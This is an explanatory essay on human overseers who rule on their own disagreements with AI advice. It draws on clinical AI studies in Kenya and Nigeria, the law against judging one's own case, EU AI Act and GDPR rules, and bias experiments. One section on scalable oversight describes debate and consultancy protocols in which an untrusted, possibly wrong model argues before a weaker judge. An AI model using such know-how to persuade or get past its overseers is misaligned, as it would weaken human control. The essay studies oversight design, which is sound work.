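# AI Oversight When the Judge Is Also a Party to the Dispute

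## What it means for the judge to be a party

In human oversight of AI, a person checks what an AI system produces and accepts or rejects it. This overseer often has a view before seeing the AI's answer. When the two conflict, the overseer usually decides which one to accept, and so judges a dispute to which they are a party. Courts have long barred people from judging their own case, but *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) calls this arrangement the dominant way of deploying predictive AI alongside human experts. Its appeal is that the overseer is already present, knows the patient or the manuscript, and is responsible for the result.

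Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, works this way. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, see the patients and type the history, diagnosis and treatment into an electronic record. A tool named AI Consult passes those notes to GPT-4o, a large language model (LLM) made by OpenAI, and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal means the model has found what looks like a serious error. The officer may accept, modify or disregard the advice, and keeps full responsibility for the patient. Njeri, a clinician who uses the tool, told Michigan Public (2026) about a child she would have sent home without it. She referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis.

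Not every ruling went so well. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a 2025 randomized trial of the tool in which a panel of family physicians examined 1,000 red alerts. The panel rated 918 of the alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the panel found 716 of these decisions unjustified. Since officers ignored only 232 alerts outright, at least 484 of the unjustified decisions involved taking some or all of the advice. The panel had not seen the patients, so its judgments carry somewhat less weight. Still, choosing between one's own plan and a machine's is plainly more complicated than giving a yes or no answer.

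The same situation arises outside medicine. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that commented on peer reviews at ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference, about an hour after reviewers submitted them. Some comments pointed to passages in the submitted paper that already answered the reviewer's objection. The reviewer alone decided whether to revise the review, and about 27% did. Similarly, an AI may flag a date as wrong in an article that an editor has already approved for publication, and the editor, satisfied with the date, may dismiss the flag. Raters, who score AI answers so that developers can train or evaluate a model, face the same problem whenever an answer contradicts something they believe.

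### Belief, record and stake

A party is someone whose earlier answer, decision or interest is at issue in the disagreement. An overseer can become one by having a prior belief, a recorded decision to defend, or a personal stake such as reputation, liability or workload. These often, but not always, occur together.

| Overseer | Belief held beforehand | Recorded decision | Personal stake |
|---|---|---|---|
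| Clinical officer facing a red alert | A working diagnosis | The entry in the patient's record | Liability, standing with the patient, time |
| Peer reviewer facing AI comments | An opinion of the paper | The submitted review | The work of revising; sometimes rivalry with the authors |
| Editor facing a correction | Confidence in the text | The approval | Reputation, especially after publication |
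| Rater facing a contrary answer | A view of the question | Usually none | Little beyond time and pay |

The rater comes closest to being a party through belief alone. Belief is also the hardest of the three to remove, because an overseer who knows enough to check an answer will often have an opinion about it.

A judge who has already recorded a decision has something more to defend. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read animal X-rays with AI help. Eight had to enter a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's findings, while the other eleven saw everything at once. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group marked it as present 65% of the time, compared with 71% for the second. The first group revised only 5% of the findings on which their provisional diagnosis and the AI differed. Those eight radiologists had also formed their view without seeing the AI's findings,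 so the experiment cannot separate the effect of recording an answer from the effect of reaching one independently. The gap between the groups is also small for a study with so few participants.

A judge's stake in a decision can grow within minutes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an early design at Penda in which the AI checked the notes only when the patient was about to leave for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the next steps, and taking them back in front of the patient was uncomfortable. Clinicians still judged their own diagnoses in the later design, but they had less to retract because Penda moved the check to the moment they leave each field of the record.

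In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) list stakes that have nothing to do with AI: prestige and career rewards, rivalry, fear of retaliation, and the little reward for careful reviewing. They argue that these influences are hard to tell apart from honest disagreement, because nobody can verify a judgment of novelty or importance at the time of the decision. They propose that whoever writes a critique should not alone turn it into a recommendation to accept or reject. The same reasoning applies to an editor who refuses an AI's correction to a text they have approved, although a colleague can check a factual correction, such as one to a date.

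An independent judge, by contrast, has given no earlier answer in the case and gains nothing from either outcome. Such a judge can still share a party's mistakes. For example, a second doctor from the same medical school may have the same wrong idea about a disease as the first.

### Biases that push both ways

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice or credit evidence that fits what one already believes. Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by the conclusion one wants to reach. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it enough.

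A clinical officer might record malaria for a woman with a fever, then see a red alert that flags her negative malaria test and suggests a urinary tract infection. Confirmation bias would lead the officer to dwell on the fever, blame the test kit and keep the malaria diagnosis. Automation bias would lead the officer to switch diagnoses because the alert is red, without questioning the patient further. Motivated reasoning could favor either diagnosis. The officer would want the alert to be wrong after just explaining malaria treatment to the patient, but would want it to be right if expecting an auditor to pull every case with an overridden alert.

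Confirmation bias can also favour the machine, if the evaluator already believes the machine is competent. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) note in *Confirmation bias* that evaluators may assume a system is highly competent simply because somebody is paying them to evaluate it. In one of their studies, people who knew that an AI model was usually but not always right became more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones, after researching them online. That result could be classed as either bias, and the final ruling alone would not be enough to tell which.

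An overseer also makes no mistake merely by holding a prior position, meaning an answer they held or recorded before seeing the AI's contrary one. Suppose a doctor considers their own diagnosis nine times as likely as the AI's, and has the track record to justify it. The AI then points out a test result that is twenty times as likely if its diagnosis is correct. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives 20 to 9 in favour of the AI's diagnosis, so the doctor should yield. If confirmation bias leads the doctor to treat the result as only five times as likely, the odds remain 9 to 5 in favour of the original diagnosis, and the doctor keeps it. The doctor's error is in underweighting the test result, not in the starting odds, and an onlooker could easily mistake it for well-founded confidence.

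### Scalable oversight, debate and consultancy

Scalable oversight is the study of how a weaker overseer can check an AI system more capable than itself. The problem seems circular, because people want AI to help with questions they cannot settle alone, yet trusting the help seems to require judging the answers. Recchia and colleagues explain that researchers commonly picture a powerful "untrusted" model and a weaker "trusted" judge, who may be a person or another model. A trusted judge can still be biased, which matters a good deal because much of the field uses the judge's verdicts as a training signal. Scattered mistakes may partly cancel out over many rulings, but a consistent bias towards what the judge already believed will not.

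In debate, a protocol that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. The judge does not need to be able to find the answer alone, as long as true arguments persuade better than false ones. A judge who already believes one of the answers puts that condition at risk, because the debater arguing for it starts ahead regardless of the quality of its arguments. Recchia and colleagues describe the ideal judge as someone with neutral priors who does not know which side the model under evaluation favours, but they doubt that real evaluators will often fit this description.

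Consultancy has only one debater, an AI system that argues for one answer. The judge can question it before accepting or rejecting that answer. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy in 2023 as a baseline for debate. Their consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, so that a judge who always deferred would be right only half the time. In a variant called open consultancy, the AI picks the answer it argues for. This is close to ordinary use, and Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy. Nobody argues the other side, so any case against the AI has to come from the judge. A judge with a prior position already has a case to make, which turns the consultancy into a debate where one debater also gives the verdict. A neutral judge avoids that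 conflict but may have no argument against a persuasive consultant that is wrong.

### Four outcomes and two rates

When the overseer and the AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is right. The overseer then either yields or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Overseer yields to the AI | Overseer holds to the prior position |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | The overseer's error is gone | The overseer's error stands |
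| AI is wrong | A right answer is lost | A right answer survives |

The adoption rate is the share of disagreements with a correct AI in which the final ruling goes to the AI. The retention rate is the share of disagreements with a mistaken AI in which the final ruling keeps the human's correct answer. A low adoption rate means overseers are keeping their wrong answers, and a low retention rate means they are giving up correct ones. Both definitions refer to the final ruling, so they also apply when someone else makes it. Berger and colleagues have measured both rates for overseers and for independent tiebreakers.

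Either rate is easy to perfect by itself. An overseer who always yields has an adoption rate of 100%, and an overseer who never yields has a retention rate of 100%, and neither is overseeing anything. To see what the rates do to accuracy, write *h* for the overseer's accuracy alone, *m* for the machine's, *A* for adoption and *R* for retention. In this notation, the formula that Berger and colleagues use is:

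accuracy = *hm* + *h*(1 − *m*)*R* + (1 − *h*)*mA*

The terms cover cases where both are right, cases where only the human is right and holds, and cases where only the AI is right and the human yields. The formula assumes that human and AI errors are independent and that nobody abandons an answer the AI shares. Here are four imaginary overseers, with the number of correct final rulings per 100 cases:

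| Overseer | Adoption | Retention | Overseer alone 70%, AI 80% | Overseer alone 80%, AI 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 100% | 0% | 80 | 70 |
| Never yields | 0% | 100% | 70 | 80 |
| Stubborn | 50% | 80% | 79.2 | 82.2 |
| Compliant | 80% | 50% | 82.2 | 79.2 |

The stubborn overseer rejects four out of five wrong corrections, but with the stronger AI still does slightly worse than someone who accepts every correction unread. With the weaker AI, an overseer with the same two rates does better than either the human or the AI alone. Judging an overseer's performance therefore requires knowing how often each side is right when they differ, as well as the two rates.

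Berger and colleagues also use signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing how people tell signals from noise, to turn the rates into two measures. Discrimination, written *d′*, is how well the overseer tells good AI advice from bad. Response bias, written *c*, is the overseer's tendency to reject advice regardless of its quality. If *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, then *d′* = *z*(*A*) − *z*(1 − *R*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*A*) + *z*(1 − *R*)]. The stubborn and compliant overseers both have a *d′* of about 0.84 and differ only in *c*, which is about +0.42 for the stubborn one and −0.42 for the compliant one.

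Being a party could plausibly worsen either *c* or *d′*. A doctor reluctant to retract might reject good and bad advice alike, which raises *c*, and telling the doctor to defer more often might be enough to correct this. If the reluctance makes good arguments look weak, *d′* falls, and deferring more often would only make the doctor accept more bad advice in exchange for rejecting less good advice.

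Real overseers can be very poor at telling good advice from bad. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers in Nigeria drafted care plans, read an LLM's critique and revised their plans as they saw fit. They followed about a third of the recommendations, but were only slightly more likely than chance to follow the ones that brought their plans closer to those of a physician who saw the same patient. The physician's plan is an imperfect standard of truth, but without some such standard, the acceptance rate would not have shown whether the workers were choosing well.

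How often the AI is right in a disagreement also depends on the overseer's skill. In a Singapore mammography study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, the AI was right in about 55% of its disagreements with consultants and about 67% of its disagreements with junior residents. Junior residents who habitually kept their own readings would therefore be wrong in a larger share of disagreements than consultants who did the same. Most of the disagreements that the AI got right were cancers the reader had missed, but the adoption rate counts a missed cancer the same as a false alarm.

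When a question has more than two possible answers, some outcomes don't fit the table. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, asked 13 clinicians to sort ear images into three categories, first alone and then, three months later, with an AI's prediction. The clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 readings. In 14 of these, the clinician ended up with a diagnosis that neither had proposed, and in at least three others the clinician replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong one. Clinicians also changed 33 correct diagnoses to incorrect ones when the AI had agreed with the correct diagnosis, so some apparent yielding in such a study may be clinicians reading the same image differently after the delay.

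## Why courts bar people from judging their own case, and where they allow it

Lawyers know the rule against judging one's own case by the Latin maxim *nemo iudex in causa sua*, "no one is judge in their own cause". The idea goes back to Roman law, and the sixth-century code of the emperor Justinian has a provision under nearly that title. Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, notes that an older Roman code seems to derive the rule from a ban on testifying for oneself. English lawyers arrived at the principle case by case. Orth (2023), in *The Right to an Impartial Judge and "Involuntary Recusal"*, describes a custom that let the lord of a manor seize cattle that strayed onto his land and hold them until the owner paid for the damage, in an amount the lord set himself. The fifteenth-century jurist Thomas Littleton objected that a lord who had lost a halfpenny could demand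 a hundred pounds.

The maxim's most famous precedent is *Bonham's Case* (1610), which Edward Coke decided as chief justice of the Court of Common Pleas. The London College of Physicians could fine and imprison people who practised medicine without its licence, and it apparently kept part of the fines. Coke complained that this made the College's officers both judges and parties, and he suggested that courts might refuse to enforce a statute with such a result. English law later dropped that suggestion. By the 1760s, William Blackstone was teaching that Parliament could make a man judge of his own case if it used clear enough words. In the United States, by contrast, the Supreme Court treated an impartial judge as a constitutional right in *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), where it threw out a conviction by a mayor who sat as judge and received part of the fine.

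In 1651, Thomas Hobbes gave two reasons why people shouldn't judge their own case. The first is that people tend to favour their own benefit, so they judge their own disputes badly. The second is that fairness gives both sides an equal claim, so if one party may judge, the other may too. Only the first reason carries over easily to a dispute between a doctor and an AI system, since equal treatment of the system isn't at issue. The claim belongs to the patient, who needs the right diagnosis whichever side proposed it. Accuracy therefore matters more in AI oversight than in a courtroom, where a litigant can complain of a biased judge even if the judgment was correct.

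*Dimes v Grand Junction Canal* (1852) shows how far courts take that complaint. Lord Cottenham, the Lord Chancellor, had upheld an order in favour of a canal company in which he owned shares worth several thousand pounds. Nobody seriously thought the shares had influenced him. The House of Lords set his ruling aside anyway, then considered the merits and decided for the company. The Lords explained that the rule covers any case in which the judge has an interest, even if the judge is not a named party. English judges had already held in 1845 that when a court has several members, one interested judge makes the decision void, even when a majority of disinterested judges supports it.

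In *R v Sussex Justices* (1924), the High Court quashed a conviction even though the magistrates had no interest in the case. They had convicted a motorcyclist named McCarthy of dangerous driving after a collision. Their acting clerk, who withdrew with them to consider the case, belonged to the law firm representing the person suing McCarthy over the same collision. The magistrates had not consulted the clerk, but Lord Hewart said that justice must "manifestly and undoubtedly be seen to be done".

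Few overseers of AI have a financial stake like Cottenham's shares. A radiologist, for example, usually earns the same whether or not the AI turns out to be right. The radiologist is a party because they have already given an answer, and courts have found that kind of involvement much harder to deal with than a financial interest.

### Judges who took an earlier part in the case

Michigan law once let a judge act as a "one-man grand jury", questioning witnesses in secret to investigate possible crimes. One such judge later tried and convicted two of his own witnesses in open court for contempt committed during the secret sessions. In *In re Murchison* (1955), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the convictions under the Due Process Clause, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure. Justice Black reasoned that the judge's memory of the secret session would probably outweigh any testimony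 in the open hearing. The judge had practically admitted this at the trial of one witness, White, when he said the record did not show White's attitude, which he called "almost insolent". White's lawyer had no proper way to cross-examine the judge about that impression.

The Court went further in 2016. About thirty years earlier, Ronald Castille, then district attorney of Philadelphia, had approved a request to seek the death penalty against Terrance Williams for a 1984 murder. By the time Williams challenged the sentence in 2012, Castille was chief justice of Pennsylvania. A lower court found that prosecutors had broken their duty to disclose favourable evidence, and it halted the execution. When the state appealed, according to Justia's *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016), Castille refused without explanation to withdraw or to refer the question to the full court. He then joined the decision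 reinstating the death sentence, and retired two weeks later.

The Supreme Court sent the case back by five votes to three, even though Castille's colleagues were unanimous and his vote had not been decisive. According to SCOTUSblog's *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016), the Court ruled that former prosecutors may not judge a defendant if they personally played a significant part in a critical decision in the case, because the danger of bias is too great. SCOTUSblog reports that the Court worried a former prosecutor might be "psychologically wedded" to the earlier position or want to appear consistent. The Court also worried that the judge might give their own knowledge of the case more weight than the two sides' arguments. The same concerns can apply to people who were never prosecutors. A peer reviewer who has submitted a harsh review may want to look consistent, and a doctor may rely on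 an impression of the patient that isn't in the notes.

Chief Justice Roberts dissented, pointing out that Castille had decided whether to seek the death penalty, while the appeal concerned withheld evidence, on which Castille had taken no position as a prosecutor. On that narrower view, earlier involvement disqualifies a judge only if the judge must decide the same question again. People overseeing AI would often be disqualified even under this test. When an AI disputes a diagnosis, the clinician has to answer the same question they answered a few minutes before.

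The phrase "psychologically wedded" comes from *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), where the Supreme Court found the danger too small to matter. A Wisconsin board had the power to investigate doctors, charge them and then decide the charges. The Court allowed this, although Coke had condemned a similar arrangement in *Bonham's Case*. The Court reasoned that bringing a charge takes only reasonable grounds, and that someone who finds such grounds can still decide later that the charge fails. Judges who issue arrest warrants preside over trials on the same basis. The Court also feared that a ban would, in its words, "bring down too many procedures designed, and working well" for a complex government. The argument about charges covers a clinician who has only noted a suspicion and ordered a test, but not one who has written down a final diagnosis.

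In *Liteky v. United States* (1994), the Court held that a judge may be "exceedingly ill disposed" towards a defendant by the end of a trial without having to withdraw. The judge formed that opinion from the evidence, and a judge who sits without a jury needs to form one. An opinion normally counts as bias only if it came from outside the proceedings. The exception is favouritism or hostility so deep that a fair judgment would be impossible, which few litigants can prove.

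*Liteky* is the best legal defence of letting overseers rule on their own disagreements with an AI. A doctor who examines a patient and concludes that the patient has malaria has formed that opinion properly, and disqualifying the doctor for it would remove the person who knows the most about the patient. But *Liteky* rests on where an opinion came from, and even a properly formed opinion can lead someone to misread the next piece of evidence. The Court was setting a minimum standard of fairness and had no data on how often judges who have already formed an opinion go wrong.

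Two American procedures treat this problem in opposite ways. Federal law bars judges from hearing appeals from cases or issues they tried. Yet when a federal prisoner files a motion to set aside a sentence, for instance because the defence lawyer was incompetent, the court's rules send it to the judge who imposed the sentence, if that judge is available. A federal appeals court defended this practice in *Carvell v. United States* (1949), reasoning that the trial judge knows the case and is unlikely to be misled by false claims about what happened at the trial. The difference makes some sense, because an appeal is mostly about whether the judge made a mistake on a record that anyone can read, while a prisoner's motion often raises facts that the judge never considered. Still, the prisoner may be asking the judge to find that a trial the judge ran was unfair.

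An AI's objection can resemble either procedure. At Penda Health's clinics in Kenya, an AI checks notes as the clinician types them, so an alert about a half-finished record works like another piece of evidence in an open case. An AI's comment on a peer review that has already been submitted, or its objection to an article that an editor has approved, is closer to an appeal. If courts are a guide, the argument for a different judge gets stronger as the first decision becomes more final and as the written record holds more of what the judge needs. By both measures, the argument is stronger for a factual error in a published article than for a bedside diagnosis that depends on how ill the patient looked.

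### Who decides whether a judge is biased

Recusal is a judge's withdrawal from a case because of an interest, earlier involvement or apparent bias. In American federal courts, the judge accused of bias usually decides whether to withdraw. Higher courts can review that decision but generally defer to it, and nobody can review a Supreme Court justice's refusal to withdraw. Courts therefore break the rule against judging one's own case in the procedure meant to enforce it. Defenders of the practice usually argue that bringing in a second judge causes delay and that the first judge knows the background.

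North Carolina tried a compromise in a 2022 case about amendments to the state constitution. The claimants asked for two justices of the state supreme court to be removed from the case. One had taken part in proposing the amendments as a legislator, and the other's father was a defendant. The court let each justice either rule on the request alone or refer it to the full court. Orth, who had filed a brief in the case opposing "involuntary recusal", argues that the court has no constitutional power to remove a sitting justice from a case, even when that justice asks the others to decide. Even if the court does have that power, the compromise is weak because a justice who doesn't notice their own bias has no reason to refer the question.

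Justice Kennedy made a similar point in *Williams*: "Bias is easy to attribute to others and difficult to discern in oneself" (quoted in Nonprofit Quarterly's *SCOTUS Finds Judicial Bias in 30-Year-Old Murder Case*). Surveys of judges support him. In *Does Unconscious Racial Bias Affect Trial Judges?* (2009), Rachlinski, Johnson and colleagues asked judges at a conference how well they avoided racial prejudice in their decisions, compared with the other judges there. Of the 36 who answered, 35 placed themselves in the better half. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich asked federal magistrate judges how often higher courts overturned their rulings. About 88% believed that at least half of their colleagues were overturned more often.

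These surveys show that judges as a group overrate themselves, as people generally do in laboratory studies of bias, but not how often judges are wrong to refuse to withdraw. To measure that, researchers would need outsiders to rule on the same requests, and would still have to decide whose ruling was correct. AI oversight is easier to study in this respect because a biopsy or laboratory test can often settle who was right.

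### Vermeule's case against the maxim

Vermeule, a law professor at Harvard, calls the maxim "a misleading half-truth". Legislators in many places set their own pay and draw the boundaries of their own districts. Federal judges rule on lawsuits about judicial salaries, and agencies decide cases they brought under rules they wrote. Given so many exceptions, he argues, it is never enough to object that an arrangement makes someone judge in their own case. One must also ask whether any arrangement could avoid the conflict and, if so, whether avoiding it would do more good than harm. His argument is about public institutions, but each of its premises has a counterpart in AI oversight.

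One argument for letting people judge their own case is that someone has to decide it. A supreme court with the last word on the limits of its own power is judging its own case. If the legislature had the last word instead, it would have the same conflict. Courts accept a practical version of this argument, called the rule of necessity, which lets a judge with an interest in a case hear it if every other judge would have the same interest. English judges gave the example of a lawsuit against all the judges of the only court that could hear it. Vermeule doubts that the rule is always necessary, since a court could decline to hear a case about its own members' salaries.

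The premise is convincing when the dispute is about who holds final power, but much weaker when it is about an X-ray. A second radiologist can give the final answer without having an earlier answer of their own to defend. In AI oversight, necessity mostly depends on staffing. A clinician alone on a night shift has to rule on the AI's objection because nobody else is there, but that justification no longer applies once the day shift arrives.

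**Independent judges take money and time.** Vermeule's example is local tennis tournaments, where referees for every match would be too expensive. Until the last rounds, players call the balls on their own side of the net. In theory this keeps them honest, since a player who cheats can expect the opponent to do the same. Vermeule concedes that the arrangement is fragile and that self-serving calls become more common as the match goes on.

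The tournament also suggests an answer, which is to pay for referees only where the result matters most. An organization that uses AI needs a second judge only when the overseer and the AI disagree, and it could limit that to disagreements in which a mistake would do serious harm. AI oversight lacks the tennis players' mutual restraint, because a doctor who unfairly dismisses an alert doesn't have to fear an unfair call from the AI in return.

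**The people who know most are often partial.** *Liteky* rests on this premise, which is also Vermeule's strongest. Courts exclude jurors who already know about a case, which makes juries more impartial but less informed. Legislators who draw their own districts know things about local communities that they might not be able to write down for an outside commission. Similarly, a doctor may have noticed that a patient was confused or frightened without recording it.

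However, an informed person can pass on knowledge without also giving the verdict, as witnesses do at trial. The doctor could tell a colleague what the notes leave out and let the colleague decide. *Murchison* adds a reason to prefer this, since a judge who relies on private knowledge never has to answer questions about it. The premise therefore holds only for knowledge that people cannot put into words or do not have time to explain. How much accuracy depends on such knowledge will differ between a busy clinic and an editor's desk, and legal argument cannot settle it.

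**Outside judges can gain control over the people they judge.** The framers of the U.S. Constitution considered letting the states pay members of Congress. Alexander Hamilton warned that "those who pay are the masters of those who are paid", and the framers let Congress set its own pay by law. Vermeule counts this as a sensible violation of the maxim against judging one's own case, because state pay would have made federal legislators dependent on the states.

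Choosing the wrong outside judge can ruin oversight, even though a clinician doesn't need protection from a colleague in the way that a legislature needs protection from a rival government. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an example from Poland, where employment offices used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups. The paper is by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Advisers could override the algorithm, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Those managers had given no earlier answer about the job seeker, but they had a stake in the outcome, and an independent judge has to be free of both.

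**Self-interest makes people act.** Vermeule takes this premise from defenders of legislative self-government, who argued that no outsider would guard a chamber's rights as carefully as the chamber itself. Likewise, a doctor who will treat a patient next week may read an alert about her more carefully than a colleague who will never meet her. Courts make use of this motivation by letting each side argue its own case while someone else decides it. An overseer could likewise write a short defence of the original answer for a second reader. That would take more of the overseer's time, so the objection about resources would apply here too.

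**Other safeguards may be enough.** The framers worried that a majority in Congress might expel its opponents, so they required a two-thirds vote but still let each chamber expel its own members. Vermeule concludes that designers should consider how much another precaution would add to those already in place, and stop when its drawbacks would outweigh its benefits.

The adoption and retention rates make that test fairly precise. Let *p* be the share of disagreements in which the AI is right. If an independent judge would have rates *A′* and *R′* where the overseer has *A* and *R*, then the gain in correct rulings per disagreement is

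*p*(*A′* − *A*) + (1 − *p*)(*R′* − *R*).

Suppose that the AI is right in 60% of disagreements, and that handing them to a colleague raises adoption from 50% to 70% but lowers retention from 80% to 70%. The net gain is (0.6 × 0.2) − (0.4 × 0.1) = 0.08, or eight more correct rulings per hundred disagreements. If the colleague spends ten minutes on each disagreement, every additional correct ruling takes a little over two hours of work. That is little time to spend correcting a missed cancer but a lot for a misplaced comma. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates what Vermeule's argument leaves open. He gives good reasons why the net effect might be negative, and he says himself that nobody can weigh the gains against the losses in the abstract.

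Less burdensome safeguards also have to work for the case at hand. Reviewing a sample of rulings can reveal that overseers dismiss too many good alerts, but as the EDPS points out, such a review comes after the decision has taken effect. Requiring written reasons has an effect sooner, but the person writing them wants the original answer to stand.

### What European rules require of a human reviewer

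Neither of the two main EU laws on the subject requires a reviewer who had no earlier part in the case. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. Its consolidated text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. The article does not mention the opposite problem of overseers who cling to their own answers, and someone with all these abilities could still reject every correct AI warning.

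*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the obligations for many high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also stresses that the oversight duty concerns the power to override the system, so placing a person next to the system does not satisfy it.

Article 14 comes closest to requiring an independent judge in its rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum. The verifiers also don't have to be new to the case. *Recital 73*, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows one of them to be the person operating the system. The check applies only to matches that somebody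 wants to act on, so it guards against accepting a false match but doesn't require a second person to look when an operator wrongly rejects a true one.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects, such as an automatic refusal of credit. Where the law permits such decisions on the basis of a contract or consent, the affected person can obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Official guidelines add that the reviewer must have the authority and ability to change the result and must consider all the relevant data. They don't require the reviewer to come from outside the organization, and Article 22 refers to intervention "on the part of the controller", the organization responsible for the decision.

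Such a reviewer will often have no prior position, because a machine made the first decision, but may still have a stake as an employee. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Article 22 mostly doesn't cover the usual case, in which an overseer rules on their own disagreement with an AI, because a decision is not "solely" automated if a person really weighs the AI's advice. The right to contest is therefore weakest where the reviewer is most likely to be defending an earlier answer.

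*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) draws a related distinction between people who are a necessary part of each decision and people who monitor a process and step in when needed. It calls only the second group "human overseers" and argues that their involvement under Article 14 may protect people better than the mere presence of a human in the decision chain. By this definition, a clinician who makes every diagnosis with AI advice is part of the process that needs overseeing. The definition separates the two roles more clearly than the law does, but someone still has to be found to oversee the process.

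The EDPS paper, which disclaims any legal interpretation, comes nearer to recommending an independent judge. It proposes that a second person check important decisions, either after the first person has decided or in parallel, with neither knowing the other's answer. It also passes on a proposal to rotate overseers so that they don't grow too close to the organizations they check. To reduce automation bias, the paper suggests that overseers record their own judgment before they see the system's. This gives them an independent view but also a recorded answer to defend, like the veterinary radiologists who entered a provisional diagnosis first and then seldom changed it. Recording a judgment first could be combined with a second person's check if the overseer recorded a judgment and somebody else settled any conflict with the AI.

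A visible human reviewer can reassure people without improving the decisions. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 participants in two experiments to evaluate sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants saw decisions by an algorithm alone as less fair than decisions by a human. The gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even minimally, except among Black liberals, for whom it only narrowed. In *Sussex Justices*, the court relied on appearances to demand more than the magistrates had provided, but an organization can also use appearances to satisfy the public with a reviewer who barely checks the algorithm's recommendations.

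Both the legal doctrine and the AI rules are relevant when judges use AI. The AI Act classes systems that support judicial decisions as high-risk, and a court that adopts one may ask the judges who use it to oversee it as well. *Judges-in-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) examines this arrangement, in which the judge reviews each output and decides whether to follow, disregard or override it. Banks considers judges' responsibilities, skills, motivations and biases, and concludes that the task is too big for them alone. Banks proposes a different way to involve judges in oversight, intended to protect judicial values and fundamental rights more reliably.

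One of these biases is "selective adherence", the tendency to follow an algorithm when it confirms what one already believes. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, tested for it in three experiments with between 605 and 1,345 participants. People overrode the algorithm's advice when other evidence contradicted it, but were readier to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes. A judge with that tendency could override the system often enough to look independent and still let through errors that fit the judge's own prejudices. Recusal law would rarely catch this, because parties don't seek to remove a judge for agreeing with a computer, and under *Liteky* an opinion the judge formed from the case file does not count as bias.

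*From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight* (2026) proposes moving responsibility from individual judges to dedicated oversight bodies, partly because judges may lack full control over the systems they use. Such a body could examine thousands of rulings and notice that a court's judges accept the system's advice more readily for some groups of defendants than for others. It would have no earlier decision of its own to defend in those cases. But its review would usually come after the ruling, so a judge who disagrees with a risk score at a bail hearing would still decide whether the score or their own assessment is right.

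## How people weigh evidence against their own position: laboratory experiments

Courts disqualify some judges on the assumption that people who have taken a position will misjudge the evidence against it. Psychologists have tested that assumption since the 1970s. They usually recruit people with a known opinion, show them evidence on both sides, and measure either how participants rate the evidence or how much their opinions change. The two measures lead to quite different conclusions.

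Most later work responds to an experiment reported in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979). The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about the death penalty and chose 48, half firmly in favour and half firmly against. Each student read about two invented studies, one concluding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. For each study, the student first saw a card with the result, then a longer account of the method with criticisms and replies. The researchers varied which conclusion went with which method, so a preference for one method could not explain the results.

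Participants rated how well the researchers had done their work on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters of the death penalty gave 1.5 to the pro-deterrence study, which agreed with them, and −1.6 to the anti-deterrence study. Opponents gave −0.3 to the anti-deterrence study, which agreed with them, and −2.1 to the pro-deterrence study. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) repeated the procedure with 118 people online in 2014. The table gives the average rating of the pro-deterrence study minus that of the anti-deterrence study.

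| | 1979 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters, how well done | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Supporters, how convincing | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Opponents, how well done | −1.8 | −2.8 |
| Opponents, how convincing | −2.2 | −2.2 |

Few findings in social psychology of that age replicate so closely. The experiment's more famous result, that the same evidence apparently drove the two sides further apart, did not replicate as well. It came from the students' own reports of how their opinions had changed. Supporters said they had ended up 1.5 points more in favour of the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points more against. But when they had seen only the result cards, both sides reported moving with the evidence. Supporters reported shifting 0.7 points against the death penalty after the anti-deterrence result, and reported a shift in the other direction only after reading the details and criticisms.

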